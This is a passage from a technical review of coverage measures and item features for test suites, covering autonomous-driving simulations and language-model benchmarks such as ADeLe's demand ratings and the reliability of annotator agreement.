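The samples also overlap heavily. The lane-keeping suite has 2,541 failures, so two samples that each contain 1,875 of them must share at least 1,209. Thirty such samples are much weaker evidence than thirty separately built suites, and the significance tests do not correct for the overlap.

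The design also partly explains the weak results for the other two measures. Every sample contained 2,500 scenarios drawn at random from the same two groups, so the area of the suite was unlikely to vary much. The moderate correlation for coverage is more surprising, because coverage is the area of the suite divided by the area inside the boundary. If the boundary had been the same for every sample, coverage would have ranked the samples exactly as the area of the suite did, and the two correlations would have been equal. The boundary must therefore have changed from sample to sample, and those changes account for at least part of coverage's apparent relationship with failures.

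### Whether failures are the right yardstick

Even a clearer correlation with the number of failures would be an odd reason to accept a coverage measure, because a suite can cover every relevant road and find no failures if the car is safe. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) rejects the number of failures found as a measure of coverage because the total number of failures is unknown. Neelofar and Aleti defend their coverage measure as a way to see how far a suite explores the feature space, whether or not the measure correlates with failures.

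Near-identical scenarios also inflate raw failure counts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from those four only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. The area of the failing region has an advantage in such cases because near-identical failures land on nearly the same point and add almost nothing to the area. But validating the area against the raw count judges it by the measure it is meant to improve on. A fairer experiment would compare samples with the same number of failures, some with a single cause and others with many, and check whether the area differs between the two groups.

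Other researchers have chosen different targets. The 2023 competition scores generators on how many failures with diverse features they find, rather than on the total number of failures. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) sets out a study design with more than 97,000 roads and two driving agents. It draws random suites of various sizes, without fixing the share of failures, and compares how varied the roads are with how varied the resulting driving is. This comparison is closer to the purpose of a diverse suite, since two roads of very different shapes are redundant if the car drives them in the same way.

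*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to judge tests run in simulators built from learned world models. It separately reports several figures, including coverage of the conditions the tester requested, the number of valid failures, the number of distinct ways of failing, and the share of selected cases that are valid failures rather than invalid scenarios or simulator faults. A suite with many failures but little coverage may have found only one narrow type of failure, and a suite can reach high coverage by including many implausible scenarios. Reporting the figures separately makes both problems visible. The area a suite covers on an instance space map could reasonably be one of these figures.

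No figure of this kind has settled when to stop testing. The practitioners from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

### Features known before and after a run

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues selected 6,122 of the more than 32,000 lane-keeping tests in the SensoDat collection, taking all the failures and an equal number of safe runs. Each test had 200 features. Nineteen were static features, which describe the road and are fixed before the run. The other 181 were dynamic features, which summarise the sensor readings and are available only during or after the run.

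The correlation filter reduced the 200 features to 16, and the clustering step reduced those to ten:

- Static: the length of the road, the total area covered by its curves, and the largest angle, the smallest angle and the spread of angles.
- Dynamic: the minimum steering value, the spread of steering values, the maximum steering input, the car's highest altitude, and how much the activity of its electronic stability control varied.

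The researchers trained five types of classifier on 80% of the tests and tried them on the rest. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Classifier | Dynamic only | Static only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.783 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| Neural network | 0.783 | 0.885 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.870 | 0.905 |
| Decision tree | 0.689 | 0.849 | 0.899 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.725 | 0.771 | 0.848 |

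Using both kinds of feature gave the best result every time, and Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present this as a way to predict outcomes without running the simulator. That can't be right for the last column, because nobody knows how sharply the car will steer on a new road until it has driven there, and by then the simulator has also recorded whether it left its lane. Only the static features are available before a run, and their best score is 0.889. Some of the dynamic readings may also be effects of the failure, since a car may steer hard and trigger its stability control because it is leaving the road.

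Balancing the sample also makes the predictions look more accurate than they would be on the original tests. The sample contains 3,061 failures, so fewer than one in ten of the original tests failed. On the balanced data, 91% of the static random forest's warnings were correct, but at the original failure rate, with the same error rates, only about half would be. The warnings would still be useful for deciding which roads to simulate first, because a test on a randomly picked road would fail less than 10% of the time.

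The static features don't record the order of a road's straights and bends, which the researchers consider important. The researchers describe a typical failing road as a long straight followed by a sharp bend, which the car reaches at speed. A road with the bend before the straight has the same length, the same largest and smallest angles, and the same spread of angles. A suite could therefore contain hundreds of roads of the second type and none of the first, and a map of those features would show no gap.

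The direction of a pattern can also depend on the suite. In the earlier study, roads with more right turns were more likely to defeat the BeamNG driver. In the 2026 study of the same simulator's driver, the number of left turns had a correlation of −0.59 with failure, so roads with more left turns tended to be safer. A likely reason is that the generators produce different mixtures of roads, in which the number of turns correlates with other properties. There is no obvious difference between left and right turns that would explain the result. Road length had the strongest correlation with failure, −0.71, so longer roads also tended to be safer, even though they give the car more opportunities to leave its lane.

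Dynamic features are a more basic problem for anyone looking for coverage gaps. PILOT needs a value for every selected feature to place a road on the combined map, and dynamic features have no value until a car has driven the road. An empty area on the map may represent a type of driving that the car never does, and a tester cannot tell from it which road to build. The positions also depend on the driving system. After a software update that makes the car steer more smoothly, the same roads would move, and empty areas could appear or disappear without any change to the suite.

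Features measured during a run can still show afterwards which part of the car's behaviour went wrong. Readings from an old version of the software might also help to choose which tests to repeat on a new one, though the 2026 study did not try this. Language models have both kinds of feature too. The length of a question is known in advance, but the number of tool calls the model makes to answer it is not. A map meant to reveal untested items has to use features known in advance for its axes, and features measured during the run can then help to explain the failures on the map.

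## Where features for language-model test items can come from

In the driving studies, a program computed the features from road coordinates or simulator logs. A question in ordinary language has no such formal description. Compare these two:

- In how many ways can eight rooks stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another?
- In how many ways can eight queens stand on a chessboard so that none attacks another?

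Two questions can differ by one common word and still need very different work. One asks how many ways eight rooks can be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the other asks the same about eight queens. The rook answer is 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320. The queen question has no comparable shortcut, so anyone who doesn't remember the answer (92) has to search for it systematically. It is also a famous puzzle, so many people will have seen it before and many models will have been trained on it. The text of the question doesn't show that it requires a search or that it is famous.

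Before measuring a question, researchers have to decide whether they want to capture its wording, its meaning, the abilities it requires or the trouble that models have had with it. They have tried all four:

| Source of features | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface counts and word patterns | The text | Lengths, word frequencies, readability scores | The work needed to find the answer |
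| Text embeddings | The text | A long list of numbers | Meanings that a person can read off |
| Difficulty parameters | Models' answers | How hard each item proved | The reason it was hard, and any item that no model has attempted |
| Rubric ratings | The text, a rubric and an annotator | A level for each ability or kind of knowledge on a list | Anything that is not on the list |

### Surface counts and word patterns

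*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) studies prompts used in planning software. It measures linguistic features of each prompt and uses regression to relate them to a model's performance. A program computes the features by fixed rules, without calling a language model, so they take little compute and anyone can reproduce them. However, they describe the structure of the wording, so the rooks and queens questions would get almost identical values.

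Surface features can also predict results because a question's wording gives away the answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers to pick the right answer in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers used only readability scores or counts of words and word pairs, so they could not do the reasoning the benchmarks were meant to test, but they still did clearly better than chance on several benchmarks. The researchers then compared how 44 language models scored on the questions the classifiers got right and on those they got wrong. Where word patterns predicted the answers well, many models scored higher on the questions the classifiers got right. Some models may therefore rely on the same cues, although the researchers do not consider the evidence conclusive.

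If the word "not" tends to give away the answer in one benchmark, its frequency may correlate with success, and SIFTED, the feature selection step, may keep it. The resulting map would show a real pattern in that benchmark, but an evaluator could mistake it for a general fact about how models handle negation. Checking whether the pattern also holds in other benchmarks would usually expose the mistake.

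### Text embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tested several kinds of features for predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. OpenAI's embeddings worked better than word patterns and older word vectors on new questions from the same datasets as the training questions. On other datasets, all the predictors became much less accurate. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, on one benchmark, questions with similar embeddings tended to have similar patterns of success across models. A map needs this property, which Sim and Hart found largely missing in their travelling salesman instances.

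Embeddings suit prediction better than mapping. A reader can interpret an axis that combines slack with the number of rooms, but not one that combines the 212th and 845th numbers in an embedding. The rooks and queens questions would also probably have similar embeddings, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses more readable features, which are concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can often name.

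### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where θ<sub>*j*</sub> is the model's ability and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the item's difficulty. A program finds the values that best fit the observed answers. An even simpler measure of difficulty is the share of models that get the item right.

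Both measures depend on which models took the test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculated the simpler one for MMLU, a multi-subject benchmark, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They warn against comparing the two benchmarks' values, because one set comes from 66 models released before November 2023 and the other from 72 released after June 2024.

Using such a difficulty value to explain the answers it was calculated from is partly circular. Suppose ten models answer every question by tossing a coin, and an analyst uses the share of correct answers as a feature. Each model's own result makes up a tenth of that share, so the expected correlation between the model's results and the feature is 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is above SIFTED's cut-off of 0.3, so the toolkit would keep "difficulty" as a feature that explains performance, even though all the results are random.

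Excluding a model's own results from the difficulty values used for it would remove this arithmetic effect. But the model's failures would then be explained by the failures of other models, many of which may be closely related to it.

Evaluators can also find features to measure by examining models' answers. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animals are afraid of which. They grouped the questions by the pattern of models' results and found three clusters, which largely corresponded to the animal in the correct answer. Differences between models' scores therefore partly reflected a preference for naming certain animals, such as wolves, rather than deductive ability. A program can read the correct answer from each item, so an evaluator could add the answer as a structural feature and test whether the pattern holds on new questions.

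### Rubric ratings in ADeLe

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed set of readable features for this purpose. Its collection of rated items is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *Nature* published the work in 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

Each item gets a demand level from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, where 5 includes anything higher:

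- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities: attention and search, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and spatial reasoning.
- Five cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday life.
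- Atypicality measures how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online. A familiar question may be easy because the model remembers the answer.
- Volume measures how long a competent person would need. Ten easy additions marked as one exercise have a higher volume than one addition, but the same demand for quantitative reasoning.

A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75 for a question with four options. A program computes it from the number of choices, according to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence).

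The researchers wanted levels to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a level-3 item and one in 1,000 a level-4 item. Each scale's rubric describes every level and gives three examples for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics, and its ratings mostly agreed with a consensus of human raters. It rated one medical question level 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

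These ratings do not use the tested models' answers, so an annotator can rate a new question on every scale before any model attempts it. The annotator could also separate the two chess questions by rating the queens question higher for logical reasoning and lower for atypicality. But the scales describe difficulty for people, so they will miss a property that makes questions hard only for language models unless somebody writes a rubric for it.

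Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They removed those that GPT-4o rated as clearly inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous, and a few that it failed to rate properly. They then removed about 12% of the rest because the two graders, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answer was correct. This left 16,108 items, on which they ran 15 models. Six were from OpenAI, five were from Meta's Llama family, and four were small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Scores ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

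GPT-4o thus served as annotator, quality checker, grader and test subject. The last filter favours items on which GPT-4o's answers were easy to grade, which may be partly why it was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. An evaluator mapping several models would do better to choose an annotator and graders that are not among them.

### From demands to ability profiles

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level of that scale and exclude any with a higher demand on another scale. For example, the question about the 58-year-old man has level 2 for identifying relevant information, but they exclude it from the estimate for that scale because it has level 5 for applied sciences. They then fit a declining curve to the model's success rates and measure the area under it, which is normally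 close to the level where success is 50%.

For Llama-3.1-405B, this gave an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on about 3,785 items with an average score of 62%. Adding 500 copies of the hardest items would bring the average below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models performed, unlike the difficulty and ability values from item response theory. It does depend on what the items demand besides the ability plotted on the curve, because few items require only one ability.

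The profiles differ by model type. Larger models have higher abilities on the knowledge scales, and reasoning models do better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is tentative because only about 300 items contributed to it.

One way to predict success from a profile is to subtract each demand *d* from the matching ability *a*, convert the difference to a probability with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), and average the results. For a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their arithmetic mean is 0.67, which hides the shortfall in the second ability, and their geometric mean is 0.52. Zhou and colleagues found that an average close to the geometric mean worked best, so a large surplus in one ability evidently does not make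 up for a shortfall in another.

### Predicting success on familiar and new tasks

Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a separate random forest on the 19 features for each model. They compared this method with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest on averaged GloVe word vectors, an older form of embedding, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

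The predictors were tested on held-out items from tasks seen in training, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, and the second is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to models that scored higher.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
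|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand features | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word vectors | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The demand features separated successes from failures about as well as the fine-tuned Llama model on familiar tasks, and better on new material. Once the items had ratings, training with these features took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

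The advantage of demand features is smallest for the strongest model. On new benchmarks, the AUC for o1 was 0.710 with demand features and 0.704 with the fine-tuned Llama, although the demand features were still far better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline on new benchmarks to a shortage of very hard items. The comparison with word vectors is also weak evidence about newer embeddings. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo had found that OpenAI's embeddings beat older word vectors on familiar datasets, so a fairer test would compare the ratings with a current embedding model.

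Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the *Nature* paper, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUC is not the percentage of correct predictions. The AUC for GPT-4o was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

Features other than the ability and knowledge scales also have predictive power. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. However, leaving those three out lowered performance only slightly, to 0.827 and 0.731 with the other 16 features, so the two groups overlap considerably.

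Six features did almost as well as all 19, reaching 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks. The six were unguessability, formal-science knowledge, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The researchers chose them using results from all the benchmarks, so 0.742 is probably slightly too high. Still, PILOT's recommended limit of ten features should not be a serious obstacle.

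### An illustration of ADeLe's table in instance space analysis

A limited search of preprints up to December 2026 found no instance space analysis of a language-model suite, though one may exist. ADeLe comes close to supplying the input for one, because it combines readable item features with results from several models. The following hypothetical example illustrates what would happen if an analyst ran this data through Smith-Miles and Muñoz's toolkit.

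The table would have 16,108 rows, with the 18 demand levels as features and 15 columns of results. Unguessability could be a nineteenth feature, and the benchmark's name would go in the source column. MMLU-Pro supplies 5,431 items, about a third of the total, so it would strongly influence the axes unless the analyst removed some of its items.

Each result is either right or wrong, so the definition of "good" needs care. Under the relative rule, every model that ties for the best result is good. If all 15 models fail an item, they all tie, so the toolkit would label them all good. The absolute rule avoids this by counting only correct answers as good.

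PRELIM's limit on outliers could erase a demand, just as it can erase a rare yes-or-no feature. Modelling other minds is at risk because most of the benchmarks barely test it, and more than three-quarters of the items may be rated 0 for it. The analyst should switch the limit off, since no rating on a scale from 0 to 5 can be an extreme outlier.

SIFTED's correlation cut-off is a bigger problem. The preprint shows the correlations between demands and success only as a colour chart, but it is possible to calculate how strong an effect would have to be. Suppose a demand is low for half the items and high for the other half. For its correlation with success to reach 0.3 in size, a model's scores would have to differ by at least this much:

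| Model | Overall score | Score on low-demand half | Score on high-demand half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 84.9% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 84.3% | 95.2% | 73.4% |

For a model with an overall score of 95%, no difference between the two halves would be large enough. Even if all its failures were in the high-demand half, the correlation would be only 0.23. No demand that divides the items in half can reach the cut-off for a model that scores above about 92%. Newer models would probably score higher than o1 on these items, so the filter would be least useful for the models that people most want to test. SIFTED would still keep the most strongly correlated feature for each model, but this may be the same feature for all 15 models if they struggle with the same demand.

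The analyst could lower the cut-off or run each item several times and use the success rate. In the earlier arithmetic example, averaging ten attempts raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.63 if the model's failures are random from one attempt to the next, but changes nothing if the model always fails the same items. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so an analyst would have to change that setting before using repeated runs to tell the two cases apart.

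Models that fail on the same items would make the map less informative. GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1-mini 77.0%. If o1-mini solved everything that GPT-4o solved, their results would differ on only about 920 of the 16,108 items, and the map would show GPT-4o's good region inside o1-mini's. A comparison between Llama-3.1-405B and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation looks more promising. They scored 68.3% and 69.8%, but their types suggest that Llama should do better on knowledge and the distilled model on reasoning. A map could show where each model does better.

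PILOT's linear trends may not capture well how an item's demands affect a model's success. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forest with logistic regression, which, like PILOT, uses a weighted sum of the features, the average AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.801 on familiar tasks, and o1's AUC on new benchmarks fell from 0.710 to 0.607. PILOT has a harder task because it must fit all the models with the same two axes. A weighted sum also lets a low demand cancel a high one, so an item with an extreme knowledge demand and no logic demand could share a point with an item that needs a moderate amount of both, even though a model might fail the first and pass the second.

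Many items would overlap simply because the ratings are whole numbers. Zhou and colleagues made a smaller collection by finding items whose ten nearest neighbours had very similar demands and randomly removing 90% of them. This left 6,179 items, and the ability profiles barely changed. For a map, Alipour and colleagues' thinning rule seems safer because it keeps similar items on which models' results differ.

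### Why item-level results matter

A rubric cannot supply the performance half of the table. Jiang and colleagues argue that a science of AI evaluation needs published item-level results, because evaluators cannot judge from total scores whether individual questions work as intended. They point out that educational testers routinely try questions on a sample of people and examine the responses before using the questions in a real test.

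In their analysis of MMLU-Pro, models that did well on the rest of the benchmark showed little or no tendency to answer some expert-reviewed questions correctly, a problem that total scores conceal. Such a question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded. On a map, a wrong answer key can look like a weakness of the best models. If 2% of the recorded answers in a suite are wrong, and a model that answers those items correctly scores 95% overall, two-fifths of its apparent failures are errors in the key.

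Jiang and colleagues report that OpenEval contains more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses, an average of about 36 responses per item. The other 2026 paper on OpenEval gives different totals, presumably because it describes a different version of the archive. OpenEval includes results but not ADeLe's demand ratings. OpenEval and ADeLe both include questions from MMLU-Pro, so an evaluator could match the questions they share and build a small version of the table without running any models.

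The main objection to publishing item-level data is that developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later scores. Some researchers therefore want benchmark data encrypted or available only through a closed interface. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favors those who already have the data, and that open records help others detect contamination.

The input table for instance space analysis needs only an identifier, the feature values and the results for each item, so an evaluator could publish the table and keep the questions private. Other researchers could rebuild the map and test different settings, but they could not check the ratings or add a feature the original annotators had overlooked.

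## Whether item features can be measured reliably

Instance space analysis treats every number in its feature table as exact. This is reasonable for a timetable's slack, which a program computes by a fixed rule. But ADeLe's demand levels, from 0 to 5, are a language model's judgements. Another annotator, or the same one on a second try, might give a different number. The reliability of a map based on these ratings depends on how often they differ and by how much.

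### Four checks on a rating

"Reliable" can refer to several properties. If an annotator gives the eight-queens question a 4 for logical reasoning, evidence that the score has one of these properties doesn't establish that it has the others.

- Repeatability: the same annotator rates the same text again and gives it another 4.
- Agreement between annotators: a second person or model using the same rubric also gives it a 4.
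- Stability under rewording: the rating stays at 4 if somebody rephrases the question without changing the work it requires.
- Validity: the 4 reflects how much logical reasoning the question needs, and not, for instance, how technical it looks.

An annotator who rated each question by its length instead of the reasoning it requires would do well on the first check, and also on the second if all the other annotators did the same, even though the ratings would not measure reasoning.

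The share of exact matches is a crude measure of agreement, because it treats a gap of one level like a gap of four and gives credit for lucky matches. Cohen's weighted kappa corrects for both. In its linear form it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{observed}}}{\bar d_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{observed}}$ is the average gap, in levels, between two annotators' ratings of the same item, and $\bar d_{\text{chance}}$ is the average gap to expect after shuffling one annotator's ratings among the items. If the gap is 0.4 levels and shuffling would raise it to 1.0, κ is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

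ADeLe's developers report a different index, *r*<sub>WG</sub>. It compares the variance of an item's ratings with the variance expected if annotators picked levels at random, which is (6² − 1)/12 ≈ 2.92 for six levels. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so *r*<sub>WG</sub> is 1 − 0.5/2.92 ≈ 0.83. For ratings two levels apart, *r*<sub>WG</sub> is 0.31.

Ratings can have a high *r*<sub>WG</sub> even when κ is 0. Suppose two annotators rate 100 items for modelling other minds. Each gives ten items a 1 and the rest a 0, but only one item gets a 1 from both. They differ by one level on 18 items, so the average *r*<sub>WG</sub> is 0.97. They would also differ on about 18 items if their ratings were randomly shuffled across items, so κ is 0, and one annotator's ratings don't help predict which items the other thinks need the ability. κ is the more relevant measure for a map because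 a map depends on differences between items.

### What rating errors do to the map

Rating errors first affect which features get onto the map. Define a feature's reliability as the share of the variance in its ratings that comes from real differences between items. If the errors are random, the observed correlation with a model's success is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a true correlation of 0.35 and a reliability of 0.7, it is

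$$0.35 \times \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

This correlation is just below SIFTED's cut-off of 0.3, so the program would normally discard the feature. Averaging the ratings of two annotators with independent errors would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.7/(1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.82 and the correlation to 0.32, so the program would keep the feature. Running one language model twice would probably help less, because both runs may make the same errors in applying the rubric.

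Many of ADeLe's scales are close enough to the cut-off for this to matter. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues correlate each demand with success, using only the items on which no other demand is higher. The correlation is above 0.25 in size for 14 of the 18 scales. At a reliability of 0.7, an observed 0.25 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.30. (They use rank correlations and SIFTED uses Pearson's, so the comparison is approximate.)

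Errors in the features that survive then move items around the map. PILOT multiplies an item's features by the matrix *A*, so if the feature errors have covariance matrix Σ, the position errors have covariance *A*Σ*A*ᵀ. Take the three-feature projection used earlier, and suppose the errors are independent with a variance of 0.25 each:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T} = 0.25\,AA^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

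Each coordinate has a standard error of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the items have a standard deviation of only 1.41 along each axis. Two items with identical true features would typically be plotted about 1.4 apart.

Errors that occur together can move an item along only one axis. If an annotator overrates all three demands by 0.5 because a question looks hard, the item moves 1.0 to the right but stays at the same height, since the second and third features cancel on the vertical axis. This is harmless if every item is overrated by the same amount, because the whole map shifts together, but overrating only the items from one benchmark is much worse, since it would make that benchmark look like a separate region.

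Random errors in feature measurements are more likely to hide a coverage gap than to create one, because they can move nearby items into a narrow empty region and make it look tested. An evaluator who knows the size of the errors can add further random errors of that size to the feature table, rebuild the map a few dozen times and see which gaps persist.

### How closely annotators agree

The ADeLe supplement has the broadest evidence on ratings of language-model test items. People rated 50 items on each of the 18 scales and then settled their differences by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements after seeing one another's. The supplement gives these averages:

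| Comparison | Average *r*<sub>WG</sub> |
|---|---|
| People with one another, before the Delphi process | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o with the human consensus | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the human consensus | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the human consensus | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o with itself, after a change in the order of answer options | 0.92 |

(The supplement prints 0.74 for the Llama model, but its 18 values average 0.77.)

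GPT-4o's 0.86 does not show that it rates better than a person, because it measures agreement with a consensus, while the 0.83 measures agreement between individuals. A consensus is easier to agree with because it removes many individual errors. An *r*<sub>WG</sub> of 0.86 also allows for more error than it seems to. By the usual formula, it would result if about four-fifths of GPT-4o's ratings were one level off, or if a fifth were two levels off.

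The reliability this implies depends on how widely the ratings vary. If GPT-4o and the consensus are equally error-prone, each has an error variance of about 0.4. Reliability is then about 0.73 on a scale where the ratings have a variance of 1.5, but only about 0.33 if most items get a 0 and the variance is 0.6. Several scales have many zeros. On spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o and the consensus both gave 29 of the 50 items a 0. The researchers could use their existing ratings to calculate weighted kappas for the 18 scales, which would show which scales are precise enough for a map.

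The averages also combine scales of different quality. GPT-4o scored 0.94 for natural-science knowledge but 0.75 for applied-science knowledge. On formal-science knowledge, one of the six features that best predict success, GPT-4o scored 0.81, DeepSeek-V3 0.67 and the Llama model 0.54.

Some individual disagreements are large. A multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization was rated 0 for applied-science knowledge by human consensus and 4 by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's level is higher in all six examples of disagreement listed in the supplement. Six examples don't establish a general tendency, but it would be worth checking for one, because errors in one direction don't average out.

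GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so its annotation errors might coincide with its errors on the test items. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.06 between the two, which is reassuring overall, but the correlations for individual scales range from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 items per scale, chance alone could produce most of that range, so this check can't rule out a problem on a particular scale.

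The last row of the table comes from 200 multiple-choice questions whose answer options the researchers shuffled. Everyday knowledge was the least stable scale, at 0.74. The supplement does not report what happens when GPT-4o rates an unchanged question twice, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the new order. The researchers did not try rewording the questions, which would be a harder test.

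Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report weighted kappas in *KLEAR*. They labelled 7,340 Korean multiple-choice questions on two four-level scales. The knowledge scale runs from none to specialised professional knowledge, and the application scale runs from plain recall to deciding which of several competing rules governs a case. Two people independently labelled 60 of the questions, and the researchers compared their labels with GPT-5.4's. They ran GPT-5.4 with and without a worked solution it had written earlier, after seeing the correct answer.

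| Comparison | Knowledge (κ) | Application (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with people, using the worked solution | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 with people, without it | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Showing annotators the worked solution improved agreement on one scale and reduced it on the other, so whatever they see besides the question affects the measurement. An evaluator who changed this material halfway through a suite would effectively be using two different scales. GPT-5.4's lead over the human pair on application (0.69 against 0.60) could be due to chance, since there were only 60 questions.

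The two people also disagreed about where one level ends and the next begins. One assigned "school-level knowledge" to 14 of the 60 questions and the other to five, while GPT-5.4 with the worked solution assigned it to 21. The sample probably inflates κ for the application scale, because Kim and colleagues took 15 questions from each level, whereas 61% of the full set is at the lowest level. With less variation between questions, the same errors would give a lower κ.

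*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, though for tendencies such as risk aversion and cooperativeness, not abilities. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items, each with an intended range on a scale from −3 to +3. The range covers the strengths of a tendency at which a model should still choose the right option. GPT-5.1 then judged each item's range from the rubric and the item, without seeing the intended range. Of the 8,374 usable judgements, 30.5% matched the intended range exactly and 83.2% were within one level at both ends.

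There were only six possible intended ranges, and several differ from each other by just one level. Picking one at random would give an exact match 17% of the time and come within one level 44% of the time. GPT-5.1 did much better than that, but these chance rates make its 83.2% less impressive than it first looks.

The annotator tended to extend short ranges and trim long ones, so exact matches varied from 7.7% for items with the range 0 to +3 to 59.7% for those with the range −2 to +3. These errors almost cancelled out, leaving the average width off by only 0.02 levels, so an evaluator who checked only the average error would have concluded that the annotator was unbiased. On a map, such errors would place unlike items too close together, and rating more items would not correct them.

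Romero and colleagues call their comparison a test of internal consistency. One language model wrote the items from the rubrics and another rated them with the same rubrics, so the two models could agree perfectly even if a rubric described the tendency badly.

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, collected 776 reading comprehension items, each a passage and a statement to check against it. Three experts recorded whether the evidence was in one sentence, in several or missing, and how much the statement's wording differed from the evidence. The researchers then asked eight language models for the same labels. The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores.

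| Feature | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the evidence | 87.0 | 74.8 |
| Change of wording, three levels | 84.9 | 82.0 |
| Change of wording, five levels | 83.0 | 61.3 |

The experts' scores are somewhat too high because the researchers scored the experts' first labels against final labels derived from those same labels, and dropped items on which no two experts agreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

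A model's ability to answer a question is weak evidence that it can describe what the question demands. GPT-4o scored 84.4 at judging the statements, but no model scored above 47.7 at counting the sentences needed as evidence. The models also often missed changes in word order. For the statement "The diamonds were bought from Africa", GPT-4o labelled the content words as being in the same order as in the passage, which has "She bought a bag of diamonds from Africa." Qwen3-32B labelled both features less accurately with its thinking mode switched on.

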